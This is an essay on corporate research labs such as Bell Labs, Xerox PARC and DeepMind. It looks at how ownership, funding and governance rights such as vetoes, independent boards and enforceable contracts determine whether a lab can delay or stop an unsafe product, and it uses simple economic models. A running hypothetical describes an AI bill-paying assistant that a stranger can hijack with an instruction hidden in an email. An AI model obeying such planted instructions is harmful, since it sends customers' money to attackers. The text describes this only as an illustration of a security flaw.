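# Research Labs Inside Corporations: How Ownership and Funding Affect Their Power to Delay or Stop Unsafe Products

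## Corporate research labs: who owns them, who pays and who decides

A corporate research lab is a group of scientists and engineers a company employs to study and invent things, usually apart from the people who make and sell its products. General Electric (GE) set up the oldest central lab of this kind in the United States in 1900. The telephone company AT&T followed with Bell Labs in 1925, and IBM with its Watson laboratory in 1945 (National Academies Press, *Industrial Laboratories and Research in Condensed-Matter and Materials Physics*). Several organisations that now build the most advanced AI systems are corporate labs or depend on a large company for money and computing power.

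People in a corporate research lab often know more about a new product's dangers than anyone else in the company, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Whether they can delay or stop a product they think is unsafe depends on who owns the lab, who pays for it and what special rights it has obtained.

Corporate labs can have research freedom, product influence and safety autonomy in different degrees, with plenty of one and very little of another. Research freedom is the freedom to choose what to study. Product influence is the ability to get the lab's ideas into what the company sells. Safety autonomy is the ability to act on the lab's own judgement of a product's risks when its owner would prefer otherwise. A researcher who joined GE's lab in the 1960s recalled that his first manager spent thirty years there without once visiting a GE business; by 2003, he said, people visited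 twice a week. The older lab had a great deal of research freedom and not much product influence, and the later one had roughly the reverse. Neither fact shows whether GE's scientists could have held back a dangerous product.

Four labs matter most in what follows.

DeepMind is an AI company founded in London in 2010. Its founders negotiated safety terms when they sold it to Google in 2014, and it has belonged to Google's parent, Alphabet, since 2015. In 2023, Google merged it with another of its AI teams to form Google DeepMind. Almost all of its funding comes from the Alphabet group.

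Bell Labs belonged to AT&T from 1925 to 1996, then to Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T spun off, and has belonged to Nokia since 2016. While it had a telephone monopoly, AT&T could add what MIT Technology Review calls a "research tax" to every call and sale.

Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, opened in 1970 as part of the copier maker Xerox. It became a Xerox subsidiary in 2002 and passed to the non-profit institute SRI International in 2023. Xerox's headquarters funded it in its best-known years, and later it also sold research to outside clients.

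Genentech, a biotechnology company founded in California in 1976, sold a majority stake to the Swiss drug maker Roche in 1990, and Roche bought the rest in 2009. Genentech has funded its research with sales of its own medicines and money from Roche. For part of that time, an agreement governed relations between the two companies.

### Ownership

A lab's parent company, or parent, owns the lab and can appoint or remove its directors or managers. Many labs are divisions, which are parts of the parent, and the head of a division is an employee who reports to someone more senior. Others are subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies that the parent owns. A subsidiary has its own board of directors and can sign contracts, employ people and hold patents in its own name.

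Formally, the subsidiary's board is in charge. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. But it also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any or all directors, with or without cause. A parent that holds every share can therefore remove the subsidiary's directors on its own.

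British law is similar, and it matters here because DeepMind grew up as a London company. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can remove a director by ordinary resolution (a simple majority), regardless of any agreement between the company and the director. The director has the right to speak at the meeting, can ask the company to circulate a written defence, and keeps any claim to compensation. *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?*, a guide by the law firm LegalVision, gives the notice period as 28 days.

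A parent company that wants to override its subsidiary's board quickly has other options. *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008* contain a standard rulebook for private British companies. Under it, shareholders can appoint new directors by ordinary resolution, so a parent could add enough friendly directors to outvote the rest. Shareholders can also order the directors to do or not do something specific, such as release a product, by special resolution, which requires three quarters of the votes. Directors can also revoke any power they have delegated, so a subsidiary's board can withdraw the powers it has delegated to a safety committee whenever it wants.

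Delaware courts expect the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary to manage it in the parent's interests, so the directors cannot simply put safety first and ignore the owner. If they hold back a product, they have to argue that doing so is good for the parent. They could often make that argument honestly, since a disaster is expensive, but the parent may see its own interests differently.

So legal separateness protects little by itself, but it makes a governance carve-out possible, meaning a special rule, board or contract that takes certain decisions away from the parent's ordinary management. The Delaware Code allows a company's founding certificate to give some of the board's powers to other people, give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. When a class of shares elects a director, only the holders of that class can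 remove the director without cause. If an independent foundation held the only share of such a class in a lab, the parent could own every other share and still be unable to dismiss the foundation's director just for being uncooperative. The parent could end this protection by buying that share. A carve-out therefore works only while an outsider holds the right and is willing to enforce it.

### Money

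A parent company that does not interfere with a lab's directors can still cut the lab's budget. A lab's budget dependence is the degree to which the people whose products it judges can cut its money, staff and computing power. This dependence varies considerably with how the lab receives its money.

| Source of money | Who can cut it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Levy on the whole business | Headquarters, often under pressure from the product units that pay | At the next budget; automatically, if the levy is a share of falling revenue |
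| Grant from headquarters | The parent's chief executive and board | At the next budget, or sooner in a crisis |
| Contracts with product units | The managers of each unit | Project by project |
| Commitment for a fixed number of years | Nobody before the end date, if an outsider can enforce it | When the term runs out |
| Outside money | The outside funder; the parent can also forbid the lab to take it | When the grant or contract ends |

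The best account of how these arrangements work in practice is *History of Physicists in Industry* (Anderson and Butler, 2008), for which researchers at the American Institute of Physics visited 15 large American companies. It relies mostly on the recollections of physicists and research managers, and its sample leans towards companies with central labs. It is good evidence of how these people experienced changes in funding, but weaker evidence of why executives made them.

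GE is the clearest example of a levy. From 1946 the company charged each business unit a share of the lab's costs, and before the 1980s this "assessed" money made up 75 to 80 per cent of the research budget. It came with few or no conditions, and the lab's director decided how to spend it. A levy spreads the cost so widely that no single product manager can punish the lab by withholding payment. Its weakness is that many units pay without seeing any benefit. By 1986 GE's units were asking why they needed a central lab, and its new head, Walter Robb, gave up most of the levy because he feared they would persuade headquarters to close it. A levy can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Lucent set Bell Labs' funding as a percentage of revenue, and a manager there told the interviewers that staff had not realised what this would mean when revenue fell. Between the 1996 spin-off and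 2003, the lab lost about a third of its staff, the same researchers reported in Physics Today (2009).

With a grant, headquarters pays for the lab out of its own budget. Alphabet now accounts for much of its AI research this way. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, a note to Alphabet's accounts, lists the pay and computing costs of developing general AI models among the costs it does not charge to its business segments. This arrangement shields researchers from the managers of individual products, but leaves them dependent on the few people at the top, who answer for the profits of all the products. It also makes a lab sensitive to a change of chief executive. Jeffrey Immelt, who took over GE in 2001, thought its lab was doing too much short-term work and moved some of the funding back to headquarters, but a successor who disagreed could have reversed this just as easily.

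Contracts with product units put the lab in the position of a supplier. After Robb's reform, GE's headquarters paid about 25 per cent of the lab's costs, all of it for upkeep, and researchers had to get the money for their research from the business units. The units had to spend something on research but could choose where. GE was very profitable at the time and the lab's total funding did not fall, but its projects became smaller and shorter. Researchers spent more time pitching to managers, and they learned which projects a business could not do without, because those got funded. Other companies moved the same way. At Kodak in 2003, headquarters paid for only 10 per cent of the labs' research. O'Reilly's *Corporate Research Laboratory and Corporate Business Development Group* cites an estimate that in the late 1990s most companies raised the share of lab funding tied to business units from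 between 30 and 50 per cent to as much as 70 or 80 per cent. For safety, this looks on its face like the worst of the five arrangements, because the manager who hears that a product is dangerous also decides whether to renew the researcher's project.

A parent company's promise to fund its lab for a fixed term, such as a set sum every year for ten years, binds the parent only if somebody else, such as a minority shareholder or a trustee, can go to court over it. Otherwise, a parent that controls its subsidiary can appoint directors who will agree to cancel the contract. Even a binding promise covers only what it names, so a parent that has guaranteed money can still withhold chips or staff. The parent also regains bargaining power as the end date approaches.

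Outside money comes from governments, customers or investors rather than the parent, which is perhaps why companies have kept it small. Most of the labs that Anderson and Butler describe held government work below about 15 per cent of research revenue. They cited rules on intellectual property and accounting, and one GE researcher mentioned a feeling that people on a government contract were not really working for the company. Corning had discouraged such contracts since about 1990 but sought them when the telecoms crash emptied its research budget. Outside money can free a lab from its parent, but usually only as far as the parent permits, and the new funder has its own aims.

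### The ladder of safety powers

In increasing order of strength, a lab's possible powers over an unsafe product are to warn, to be consulted, to delay, to veto, and to leave with the staff or the technology. A hypothetical case shows how much these powers differ. A company plans to launch an AI assistant that reads customers' email and pays their bills on 1 September. In July, testers at its research lab discover that a stranger can make the assistant send him money by hiding an instruction in an email. The head of the product unit thinks such attacks will be rare and wants to launch on time.

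If the lab can only warn, its head writes a memo. The product unit may act on it or ignore it, and the launch can go ahead on 1 September either way. The memo still has some value, because it will be embarrassing later if customers lose money.

A right to be consulted means that the launch committee must hear the lab before it decides. The testers demonstrate the attack to the committee, which must then respond. It might cap each payment at $50, or it might change nothing.

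Delay power is the ability to hold up a release for a limited time, after which someone else may decide. For example, a lab's head might be able to withhold a signature for sixty days while engineers work on a fix. If the fix turns out badly, the chief executive can launch anyway. Delay power is therefore much more useful when sixty days is enough to fix the danger than when nobody knows how to fix it.

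A lab has a veto if it can stop a release and the parent company has no lawful or practical way to override it. Suppose the company's rules require the consent of the lab's board for a release, and the board refuses. If the parent can replace the board on 28 days' notice, the lab can only delay the release for 28 days rather than veto it. If the parent has no power over the board but already has a copy of the model and engineers who know how to run it, it may launch anyway and dispute the contract afterwards.

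It is odd to rank leaving as a lab's strongest power, because it ends the parent's control over the people but does not necessarily stop the product. The testers and their colleagues can resign together in August, but the assistant normally belongs to the company, which can still launch it with whoever remains. Threatening to leave gives them power before they resign, if the parent cannot finish or maintain the product without them. A lab entitled to take the technology as well would be much closer to having a veto, provided the parent kept no copy.

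Budget dependence can weaken any of these powers even if the rules stay the same. A lab head may have a clear right to delay an assistant's launch by sixty days but hesitate to use it because the lab depends on contracts from the unit launching the assistant.

### What the histories record

Most histories of corporate labs are about research freedom or commercial success. American Heritage's *Bell Labs* is largely a list of inventions and Nobel Prizes. In the late 1990s, MIT Technology Review examined whether basic science at Bell Labs had survived the end of AT&T's monopoly, and measured the lab's health by citations, start-ups and new products. The familiar complaint that Xerox failed to exploit the graphical interface invented at Xerox PARC is about the lab's influence on products. Very few of these histories describe what happened when a scientist tried to stop a product over safety concerns.

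These histories are fairly good evidence of how quickly a new owner or source of money changes what a lab works on, but only indirect evidence of a lab's power to delay or stop an unsafe product. A company may underfund basic physics and still listen when its scientists report that a product will hurt people, or fund astronomy generously and ignore such a report.

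## The view that a lab needs rights its parent cannot take back

Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, wanted a "trustless" arrangement with Google. The word comes from cryptocurrency, where it describes a system that enforces its rules automatically, so users can deal with strangers without having to trust them. For a lab, it means that safety protections should work no matter who runs the parent company or what they want at the time.

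The main account of the founders' thinking is *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That makes it a good guide to what the founders wanted, but probably a weaker one to how Alphabet saw their demands.

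### The founders' case

Hassabis and Suleyman told Alphabet's board that an unprecedented technology needed an unprecedented structure. They meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. An ordinary company's directors answer to shareholders, who collect the profits from a release but bear only part of the harm if it goes wrong. Society accepts this for phones and search engines because courts, regulators and competitors can usually correct a mistake afterwards. If a mistake with AGI might be impossible to correct, the decision to release it has to be right the first time, and it seems rash to leave that decision to people with a financial reason to say yes.

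DeepMind's founders once suggested giving the lab the same legal structure as a non-profit because they thought AI this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in the 2021 article *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in. This was a serious objection, since DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone and few companies will keep covering losses like that for a lab they cannot direct. But it did not address the founders' concern about who could safely hold the technology, because a company can have a good claim to a return on its money and still be the wrong body to decide alone whether a system is safe.

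The founders' argument that no single company should control AGI also counts against control by the founders themselves, a few people in London. A consistent version of the view therefore gives the decisive votes to outsiders. The founders' proposed 3-3-3 board did this, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered to fund an independent DeepMind. He had already given money to OpenAI, which started in 2015 as a non-profit, and his offer to DeepMind fits the same reasoning that if a technology is too important to belong to one company, someone else has to pay for it. Outside money also makes a lab's other demands more credible, because AI research needs enormous amounts of computing power, and a lab that cannot buy any without its parent cannot seriously threaten to leave.

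Some people draw the same lesson from more recent events. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentator's 2026 post, covers the resignation of Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post says Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like this would happen, and calls the outcome "a cautionary tale". To prevent that outcome, the contract would have had to cover Google's own dealings with governments as well as DeepMind's work, and somebody outside Google would have needed the right to enforce it. The post's moral leaves out these requirements.

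A trustless arrangement is also meant to outlast the people who made it. In August 2026, Hassabis handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis became the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). He presented the change as a personal decision, and nothing in the announcement suggests a quarrel over safety. Still, if the lab's say over releases had rested on an understanding between Hassabis and Pichai, Kavukcuoglu would now have to build a new one. In Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said the lab keeps its research autonomy, which is different from the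 power to stop a product.

### Why a parent might break its promise

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, exists only at the top, because a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. The boss can lend that right to somebody lower down but can take it back at any time. A promise of autonomy is hard to enforce in court, because courts do not usually settle disputes between a company's headquarters and its divisions.

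Authority that the parent can take back can still be worth having. It rests on what economists call a relational contract, a promise that both sides keep because they would lose future cooperation by breaking it. In the model, the boss promises to approve the projects a subordinate finds because the promise makes the subordinate work harder to find them. Sometimes the subordinate proposes a project the boss would rather not do. The boss can save money by rejecting it, but the subordinate will then be less willing to work hard in the future.

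A safety lab is in a similar position, except that it finds dangers instead of projects. Its parent company may promise not to release a product the lab refuses to clear. Researchers look harder for problems, and report them more frankly, when they expect their findings to count. But they may later refuse to clear a product the parent badly wants to sell.

To see whether the parent will respect the refusal, let G be its one-time gain, in dollars, from overruling the lab. This is the extra profit from launching now, minus what the parent itself expects to lose if the lab turns out to be right. Let L be the dollar value of the cooperation the parent would lose each year afterwards, because some researchers would leave and others would stop volunteering bad news. Let r be the parent's annual discount rate, which measures how much less it values a dollar next year than a dollar today.

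If the loss starts next year and never ends, its value today is L/(1 + r) + L/(1 + r)² + L/(1 + r)³ and so on, which adds up to L/r. The parent respects the refusal only if

G < L/r

Suppose a lab contributes $500 million a year to its parent while it trusts the parent's promise, and would contribute $400 million a year after the parent broke it. L is then $100 million, and with a discount rate of 10 per cent, L/r is $1 billion.

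Suppose the lab refuses to clear a new feature for a smart speaker. Overruling it would gain the parent $200 million, less than the $1 billion in damage from breaking its promise, so the parent keeps the promise and delays the feature. A year later, the lab refuses to clear an AI assistant on which the parent has staked its whole business. Launching on time is worth $3 billion, so the parent now does better by overruling the lab and accepting the damage, even though the promise has not changed and the researchers may be just as worried.

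So a lab's success in delaying or stopping minor products is weak evidence that it could do the same with a central one. If a parent gives way only when $1 billion or less is at stake, a lab could win ten such disputes in a row and reasonably conclude that the parent respects its judgement, even though the parent would overrule it on a more valuable product.

The parent's decision depends on its estimate of the danger as well as the profit. If it believes the lab and expects the faulty assistant to cost it $2.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, G falls to $500 million and the parent waits. The calculation leaves out harm to people who cannot sue or who were never customers. The model also leaves out conscience. Some chief executives would refuse to sell a dangerous product without working out L/r, but the founders' point was that nobody can guarantee who the next chief executive will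 be.

A parent's temptation to break its promise depends on what it knows, as Baker and colleagues show by comparing bosses with different information. If the lab refuses ten products over some years, nine worth $200 million each to the parent and one worth $3 billion, the average is $480 million. A parent that could not tell the products' values apart would honour all ten refusals, since $480 million is less than $1 billion. A parent that could tell them apart would honour nine and break its promise on the $3 billion one. Most parents can tell them apart because companies forecast their sales carefully, but they find the danger hard to judge without the lab's help.

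Impatience weakens the promise too. If the discount rate rises to 25 per cent, perhaps because a rival is about to overtake the parent or the chief executive expects to be gone soon, L/r falls to $400 million. The parent still holds back the speaker feature, but it now releases a product worth $500 million that it would have held back before.

The case for binding rights is strongest for AGI. The $1 billion figure is right only if the lab stays useful forever. If the parent expects the next system to do most of the researchers' work within three years, it is risking only three years of cooperation, worth about $250 million today at a 10 per cent discount rate. The same system may also be the company's most profitable product ever. G would then be at its highest just as the researchers' goodwill was losing its value, so a promise that had worked for decades could fail on the product the founders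 most wanted it to cover.

### What each protection changes

A lab that wants more than a promise can ask for several kinds of protection, and they work on different parts of the condition.

Separate ownership gives a lab the strongest protection. If the parent does not own the lab, it has no right to overrule it, and its comparison of G with L/r no longer decides whether the lab's technology goes on sale. This is the only transfer of authority to which the economists' argument about bosses does not apply, because an independent company is not a subordinate. The protection is weaker if the former parent keeps a copy of the technology, or is the lab's only customer or only supplier of chips. Dividing the lab's shares among several companies also protects it less. Each owner would have a smaller share of both the gain and the loss from a reckless launch, so the comparison would come out about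 the same for each of them, but several owners would have to agree before anyone could overrule the lab.

A charter is a founding document that sets out the lab's purpose and powers. If the parent can amend it alone, the charter barely affects G. The parent has to hold a formal vote and perhaps explain itself in the press, and the damage to its reputation might cost it a few million dollars, against a gain of $3 billion. British law lets a company entrench a rule so that an ordinary vote cannot remove it, but the shareholders can still remove it if they all agree, and a wholly owned subsidiary has only one shareholder. A charter becomes a serious obstacle when someone outside the corporate group has to consent to any change.

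Guaranteed funding affects whether the lab will refuse in the first place, because researchers who know their budget is safe have less to fear from saying no. It does not change G. The guarantee has to cover computing power as well as cash. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many researchers at Google DeepMind are frustrated by their limited access to Google's AI chips, which Google also sells to rivals such as Anthropic. Those complaints are about doing research, and nobody has suggested that Google withholds chips to punish caution.

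Money from outside the parent gives the lab more power because it lets the lab leave. In the example, the parent loses $100 million a year if its researchers stay but are resentful. If an investor like Hoffman is ready to fund a new lab and they all leave, the parent loses the full $500 million a year, and L/r rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. The parent would then hold back the $3 billion assistant but still release one worth $8 billion.

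Independent directors make an attempt to overrule the lab less likely to succeed. On the 3-3-3 board, a majority was five votes out of nine, so Alphabet's three members would have needed at least two of the independents. Suppose the parent thinks it has a 30% chance of winning them over, and expects the lab to withdraw its cooperation even if the attempt fails. Its expected gain from trying to launch the assistant is then 30% of $3 billion, or $900 million, which is just under the $1 billion it would lose. If the parent can replace the independents, the attempt is again almost certain to succeed.

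An enforceable contract adds a penalty for breaking the promise. In the example, the parent gains $2 billion from breaking it even after counting the lost cooperation, so the expected penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the parent thinks it has an even chance of losing in court, the award would have to exceed $4 billion. Ordinary damages will rarely be that large, because they compensate the claimant for its losses, and a lab whose warning the parent ignores may lose very little money itself. The contract could set a large sum in advance, but British and American courts may refuse to enforce one that looks like a punishment.

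A court order forbidding the launch would work better, because it removes the gain from launching while it is in force. As with any carve-out, an outsider has to hold the right to request the order. The outsider also has to learn about the launch in time.

The most reliable package would therefore give the power to refuse to an outsider the parent cannot remove or buy out, back that power with the right to a court order, and promise the lab enough computing power to keep testing during a dispute. Most of the other protections are not trustless in the sense Hassabis and Suleyman meant, because they only raise how much a product must be worth to the parent before it overrides the lab. They are still useful for the many products worth less than that.

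### Rules in the wrong place

A lab and its parent have to write binding rights before anyone knows exactly what the danger will be. A contract from 2014 might have given an independent board control over AGI and left everything else to Google. The board would then have had no say in launching the assistant that strangers could trick into sending them money, because an assistant that pays bills is not AGI. A broader contract might have delayed harmless research for years. The two sides could also disagree about whether a system counts as AGI. The lab's researchers might think it can do "most intellectual work that people can do" when the parent's lawyers don't, and the side that wanted to launch would have billions of dollars at stake in the narrower reading.

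Supporters of binding rights can reply that the contract should settle who decides and leave open what counts as dangerous. A clause could require a named board's consent before any model goes on sale, and let the board work out its tests as the technology changes. Parent companies do the same thing when they keep ownership. They don't list every future decision they want to make, because ownership lets them make any decision the contracts don't assign to someone else.

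This seems right, but it makes the board much more powerful. The board will miss dangers nobody foresaw if the rule is narrow, but a broad rule requires the parent to trust the board's judgement on every product. The founders did not want to place that kind of trust in the parent. A review every few years would help the parties correct bad wording, but it would also give the parent a regular chance to press for weaker terms. That pressure would be greatest when a valuable product was waiting.

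### Misused and ignored vetoes

A lab with a veto might use it for purposes other than safety. The assistant is worth $3 billion to the parent, so the lab could offer to drop its objections in exchange for a few hundred million dollars more in its budget. It might also block a rival team's model, or be sincerely too cautious, since it would be blamed for a disaster but lose little from a delay. According to the abstract of *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, if a contract can assign only the decision rights, they should go to whoever has the most at stake. Within the company, that is usually the parent, which is an economic reason for concern about giving the lab a veto.

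The weak point in this reasoning is the phrase "within the company", because the people with the most at stake in a dangerous release may be members of the public, who have no seat on the board. Their interests are a better argument for independent directors than for giving the veto to the lab's own managers, who have careers and budgets to protect. It would also help to bar the lab from accepting money or staff in return for its consent, and to require it to give written reasons to the independent directors, who could then overturn a refusal that had nothing to do with safety.

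Splitting the decisions also creates a practical difficulty. According to the same abstract, divided control can improve efficiency unless the decisions complement each other, as decisions about safety and products often do. The lab can refuse to clear the assistant, but the product engineers have to build the fix, and their manager decides whether to give them the time. If the manager would rather wait for the lab to back down, the veto leads to a long stalemate without making the assistant safer. The lab would therefore need some say over the repair work too, which would involve it in the product business more than many researchers would like.

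A parent may also avoid the lab's veto by releasing another team's work. Google had a second AI team until the 2023 merger, and a veto over DeepMind's models alone would not have stopped Google from releasing that team's work. Having a second team also weakens the informal promise. If that team could replace all but $10 million a year of what the lab contributes, L/r in the example would fall to $100 million, and the parent would overrule the lab even on the smart speaker.

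The obvious fix is to extend the veto to everything the parent releases, whichever team built it. That is a much larger concession, because the parent would be giving an outside board control over its whole AI business to satisfy one lab. A parent is most likely to agree while it is still trying to buy the lab and the founders can sell to someone else. DeepMind's founders were in that position only until they sold the company in 2014, and they did most of their bargaining over structure afterward.

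## The view that safety is better served by influence inside the parent

Hassabis eventually gave up on an arrangement with Google that did not depend on trust. He has since said, "Safety isn't about governance structures," and he thinks a board might have failed at the crucial moment. He worked instead on earning Google's trust, which he believes gave him a place in discussions when safety issues arose.

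Hassabis reached this view after failing to get the board he wanted, which gave him some motive to favor it. But one serious argument for it is that insiders can act early. In the case of the AI assistant that strangers can trick into sending them money, a lab head whom the parent trusts might sit in on the design meetings in March and suggest that the assistant check with the customer before it pays anyone new. That would take a few weeks of work. An independent board that first sees the finished assistant in August can only clear it or hold up a launch worth $3 billion. The parent has far less to gain by overruling the lab in March than by overruling the board in August, so the insider may prevent more harm without having to refuse anything. A board could ask to see designs early too, but part-time directors cannot follow every product.

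Suleyman reached a similar conclusion, with more regret and for a different reason. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he had spent a huge amount of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make outside oversight a core part of how it was run. He called the effort painful and said that "power doesn't want that". Hassabis doubts that a board would work, while Suleyman found that even a company he considered fairly well-intentioned would resist one. If Suleyman is right, influence inside the parent may be the most a lab can get, but it might still be too little.

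### Google's reasons for keeping AI close

Pichai argued that AI was central to Google's products and that Google could not run it as a detached venture. A parent company can leave a speculative side business alone for years because its other products don't depend on that business. Google DeepMind is no longer such a business. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in his August 2026 message to staff, which he and Pichai published. Its models supply the AI answers in Google's search engine and run an app with more than 950 million monthly users.

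Google gave a second reason in 2024, when it moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, that the move would bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected it to make responsibility and accountability clearer, and to help the people who build models and those who sell them learn from each other.

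One argument for a single accountable management is that it has nobody else to blame after an accident. If a safety board and a product manager shared control of the assistant, the manager could say that the board had cleared it, and the board could say that the manager had not shown it everything. A single management can also order the repair itself, which avoids the stalemate that a lab's veto can cause.

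Google followed this reasoning only partly. It announced in the same note that other responsibility teams would go into a separate Trust and Safety group, and it presented the whole reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster. Clear accountability makes a manager careful about safety only if the chief executive punishes an unsafe launch as readily as a late one.

### When the lab's advice decides

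Baker and colleagues held that formal authority exists only at the top of a company. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain that someone lower down can still control a decision, because a boss who knows little about a question will usually follow a subordinate who knows a lot, as long as their goals are not very different.

In their model, a boss has to choose between several projects that look the same until somebody investigates them, and at least one would turn out very badly. If the boss is a parent company and the subordinate is its lab, the projects could be releasing the assistant as it stands, with a cap on payments, or after a redesign. The parent learns the facts with probability E and the lab learns them with probability e. Either can improve its chances by working harder, but that takes time and resources.

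If the parent learns the facts, it chooses the release it likes best, whatever the lab advises. If only the lab learns them, the parent accepts the lab's recommendation, because a blind choice could be disastrous. The lab then has real authority, meaning actual control over the decision, although the parent keeps the formal right to overrule it. The probability that the lab's advice decides the matter is therefore

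(1 − E) × e

Suppose the lab works at a distance from the product business, and the parent has a 20 per cent chance of learning the facts about the assistant while the lab has a 60 per cent chance. The lab's advice decides the matter when the lab learns the facts and the parent does not, which happens 80% × 60% = 48 per cent of the time, even without a veto or special board.

Trust matters here because the parent can't easily check every warning. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other side can verify it and "soft" if it can't. The trick with the hidden instruction is hard information, because the testers can demonstrate it to anyone who doubts them. A suspicion that the assistant will behave badly once millions of people use it is soft, so the parent has to decide whether to take the lab's word for it. The parent is more likely to listen to a lab head with a record of sensible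 advice than to one who has spent years negotiating for a veto.

A parent probably defers less readily than the model implies. The model's uninformed boss knows nothing about any of the projects, but a company preparing a launch usually has a good idea of the profit and knows much less about the danger. Such a company might only half believe the lab's warning and launch anyway. In the model, the boss also does nothing when neither side knows the facts, but companies often launch products because nobody has found a problem.

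### Closeness informs both sides

Now suppose the parent moves the lab in with the product teams. The researchers see the assistant's code and the customers' complaints, so their chance of learning the facts rises from 60 to 90 per cent. But the parent's managers also start to understand the researchers' work, so their chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

| | Lab at a distance | Lab close to the products |
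|---|---|---|
| Parent learns the facts and decides for itself | 20% | 50% |
| Only the lab learns the facts, so its advice decides | 48% | 45% |
| Nobody learns the facts | 32% | 5% |

A lab close to its parent knows far more than one at a distance, but its advice decides the matter slightly less often. The effect on safety depends on what the parent does with its own knowledge. If an informed parent would choose what the lab wants half the time, the lab gets its preferred release 58 per cent of the time at a distance and 70 per cent up close. With these numbers, the lab gets its preferred release more often up close as long as an informed parent would agree with it more than one time in ten. Closeness also nearly eliminates the cases in which nobody spots the danger. This is a strong argument for integration, even if the parent is not especially virtuous.

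However, closeness has drawbacks that the table leaves out. For example, the lab has less reason to investigate when the parent is better informed, because the lab's findings change the decision only when the parent doesn't already know the answer. If researchers worked less hard as a result, and their chance of learning the facts was 70 per cent instead of 90, the lab would get its preferred release 60 per cent of the time, hardly more often than at a distance.

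The lab may also become less candid. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who already knows something that would make the boss's own investigation easier. Sharing it makes the boss more likely to reach an independent view, and so to overrule the subordinate. In the simple version of the model, the lab gains from sharing only if the chance that an informed parent agrees with it is higher than the lab's own chance of learning the facts. A lab with a 90 per cent chance of learning the facts would keep quiet unless it expected the parent to agree more than 90 per cent of the time. Many safety researchers would report a danger anyway out of a sense of duty, even where the incentive discourages it. A lab with formal authority has no such reason for silence, because the parent cannot use the information to overrule it, although Aghion and Tirole doubt that this would hold in every richer version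 of the model.

The lab's influence is also weakest on the products that matter most. In the model, a boss investigates harder when more is at stake and when the subordinate's aims are further from the boss's own. A parent whose business depends on the assistant might hire its own testers and raise its chance of learning the facts to 90 per cent. The lab's advice could then decide the matter at most 10 per cent of the time, however much the lab knew. A chief executive with dozens of businesses has to rely on subordinates for most of them, but will find time for the one that the others depend on. So Pichai's reason for keeping AI close is also a reason to expect the lab's real authority over it to shrink. Aghion and Tirole predict that bosses will also keep formal authority over such activities, because bosses know them well and have a lot to lose.

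A race with competitors makes the outcome harder to predict. Aghion and Tirole find that a boss in a hurry investigates less and is more likely to approve whatever a subordinate proposes. That helps the lab if the lab makes the proposal. But in many companies the product unit proposes the launch, and a hurried boss would then be more likely to approve it.

### The trouble with outsiders

An independent board avoids some of these problems, since the parent cannot reward or punish its members as it can its own staff. But Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, objected to Suleyman that outside overseers have distorted incentives too. Like a lab with a veto, an overseer has more to fear from a disaster than from a delay. Some might block products to look tough, and others might approve them to keep an interesting post. An executive who owns shares in the company at least stands to lose money from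 a needless delay as well as from a disaster.

The objection is fair, but it also applies to insiders. Owning shares gives an executive little reason to care about harm to people who can't sue. This is a reason to have both overseers and executives involved, since overseers who are too cautious and executives who are too eager might correct each other.

Google tried using an outside advisory council on AI in 2019. Suleyman, who had already set up a review panel for DeepMind's health work, told Wiblin that it took two years to get the council started. Kent Walker (2019), a Google executive, announced it on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a philosopher of digital ethics and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year and advise on hard cases such as facial recognition.

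TIME reported that within a week of Google announcing the council, one appointee had declined to serve and Google employees had petitioned against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Critics called her past remarks transphobic and homophobic. Campaigners also pressed other members to resign. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had ever met.

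The episode gives Brin's objection some support. The members had their own colleagues and audiences to consider, and some came under pressure unrelated to product safety. But the episode offers little evidence of how well outsiders judge products, because the council never got to review one. Bryson (2019), a computer scientist on the council, writes in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that Google had planned to spend a whole day of the first meeting having members "stress test" its draft policy on face recognition. She says Google had looked for people who knew things it didn't and who would criticise it forcefully.

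The council would have been weak even if it had survived. Suleyman said it could not legally block a technology or investigate beyond its remit, and it depended on what the company chose to show it. At best it had a right to be consulted, and Google could abolish it with a short note on a web page. A board with a veto and members Google could not dismiss would have faced the same public anger, but Google could not have responded by closing it. The council's failure is therefore better evidence against advisory panels than against the kind of board DeepMind's founders had wanted.

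### What happens when the insider moves

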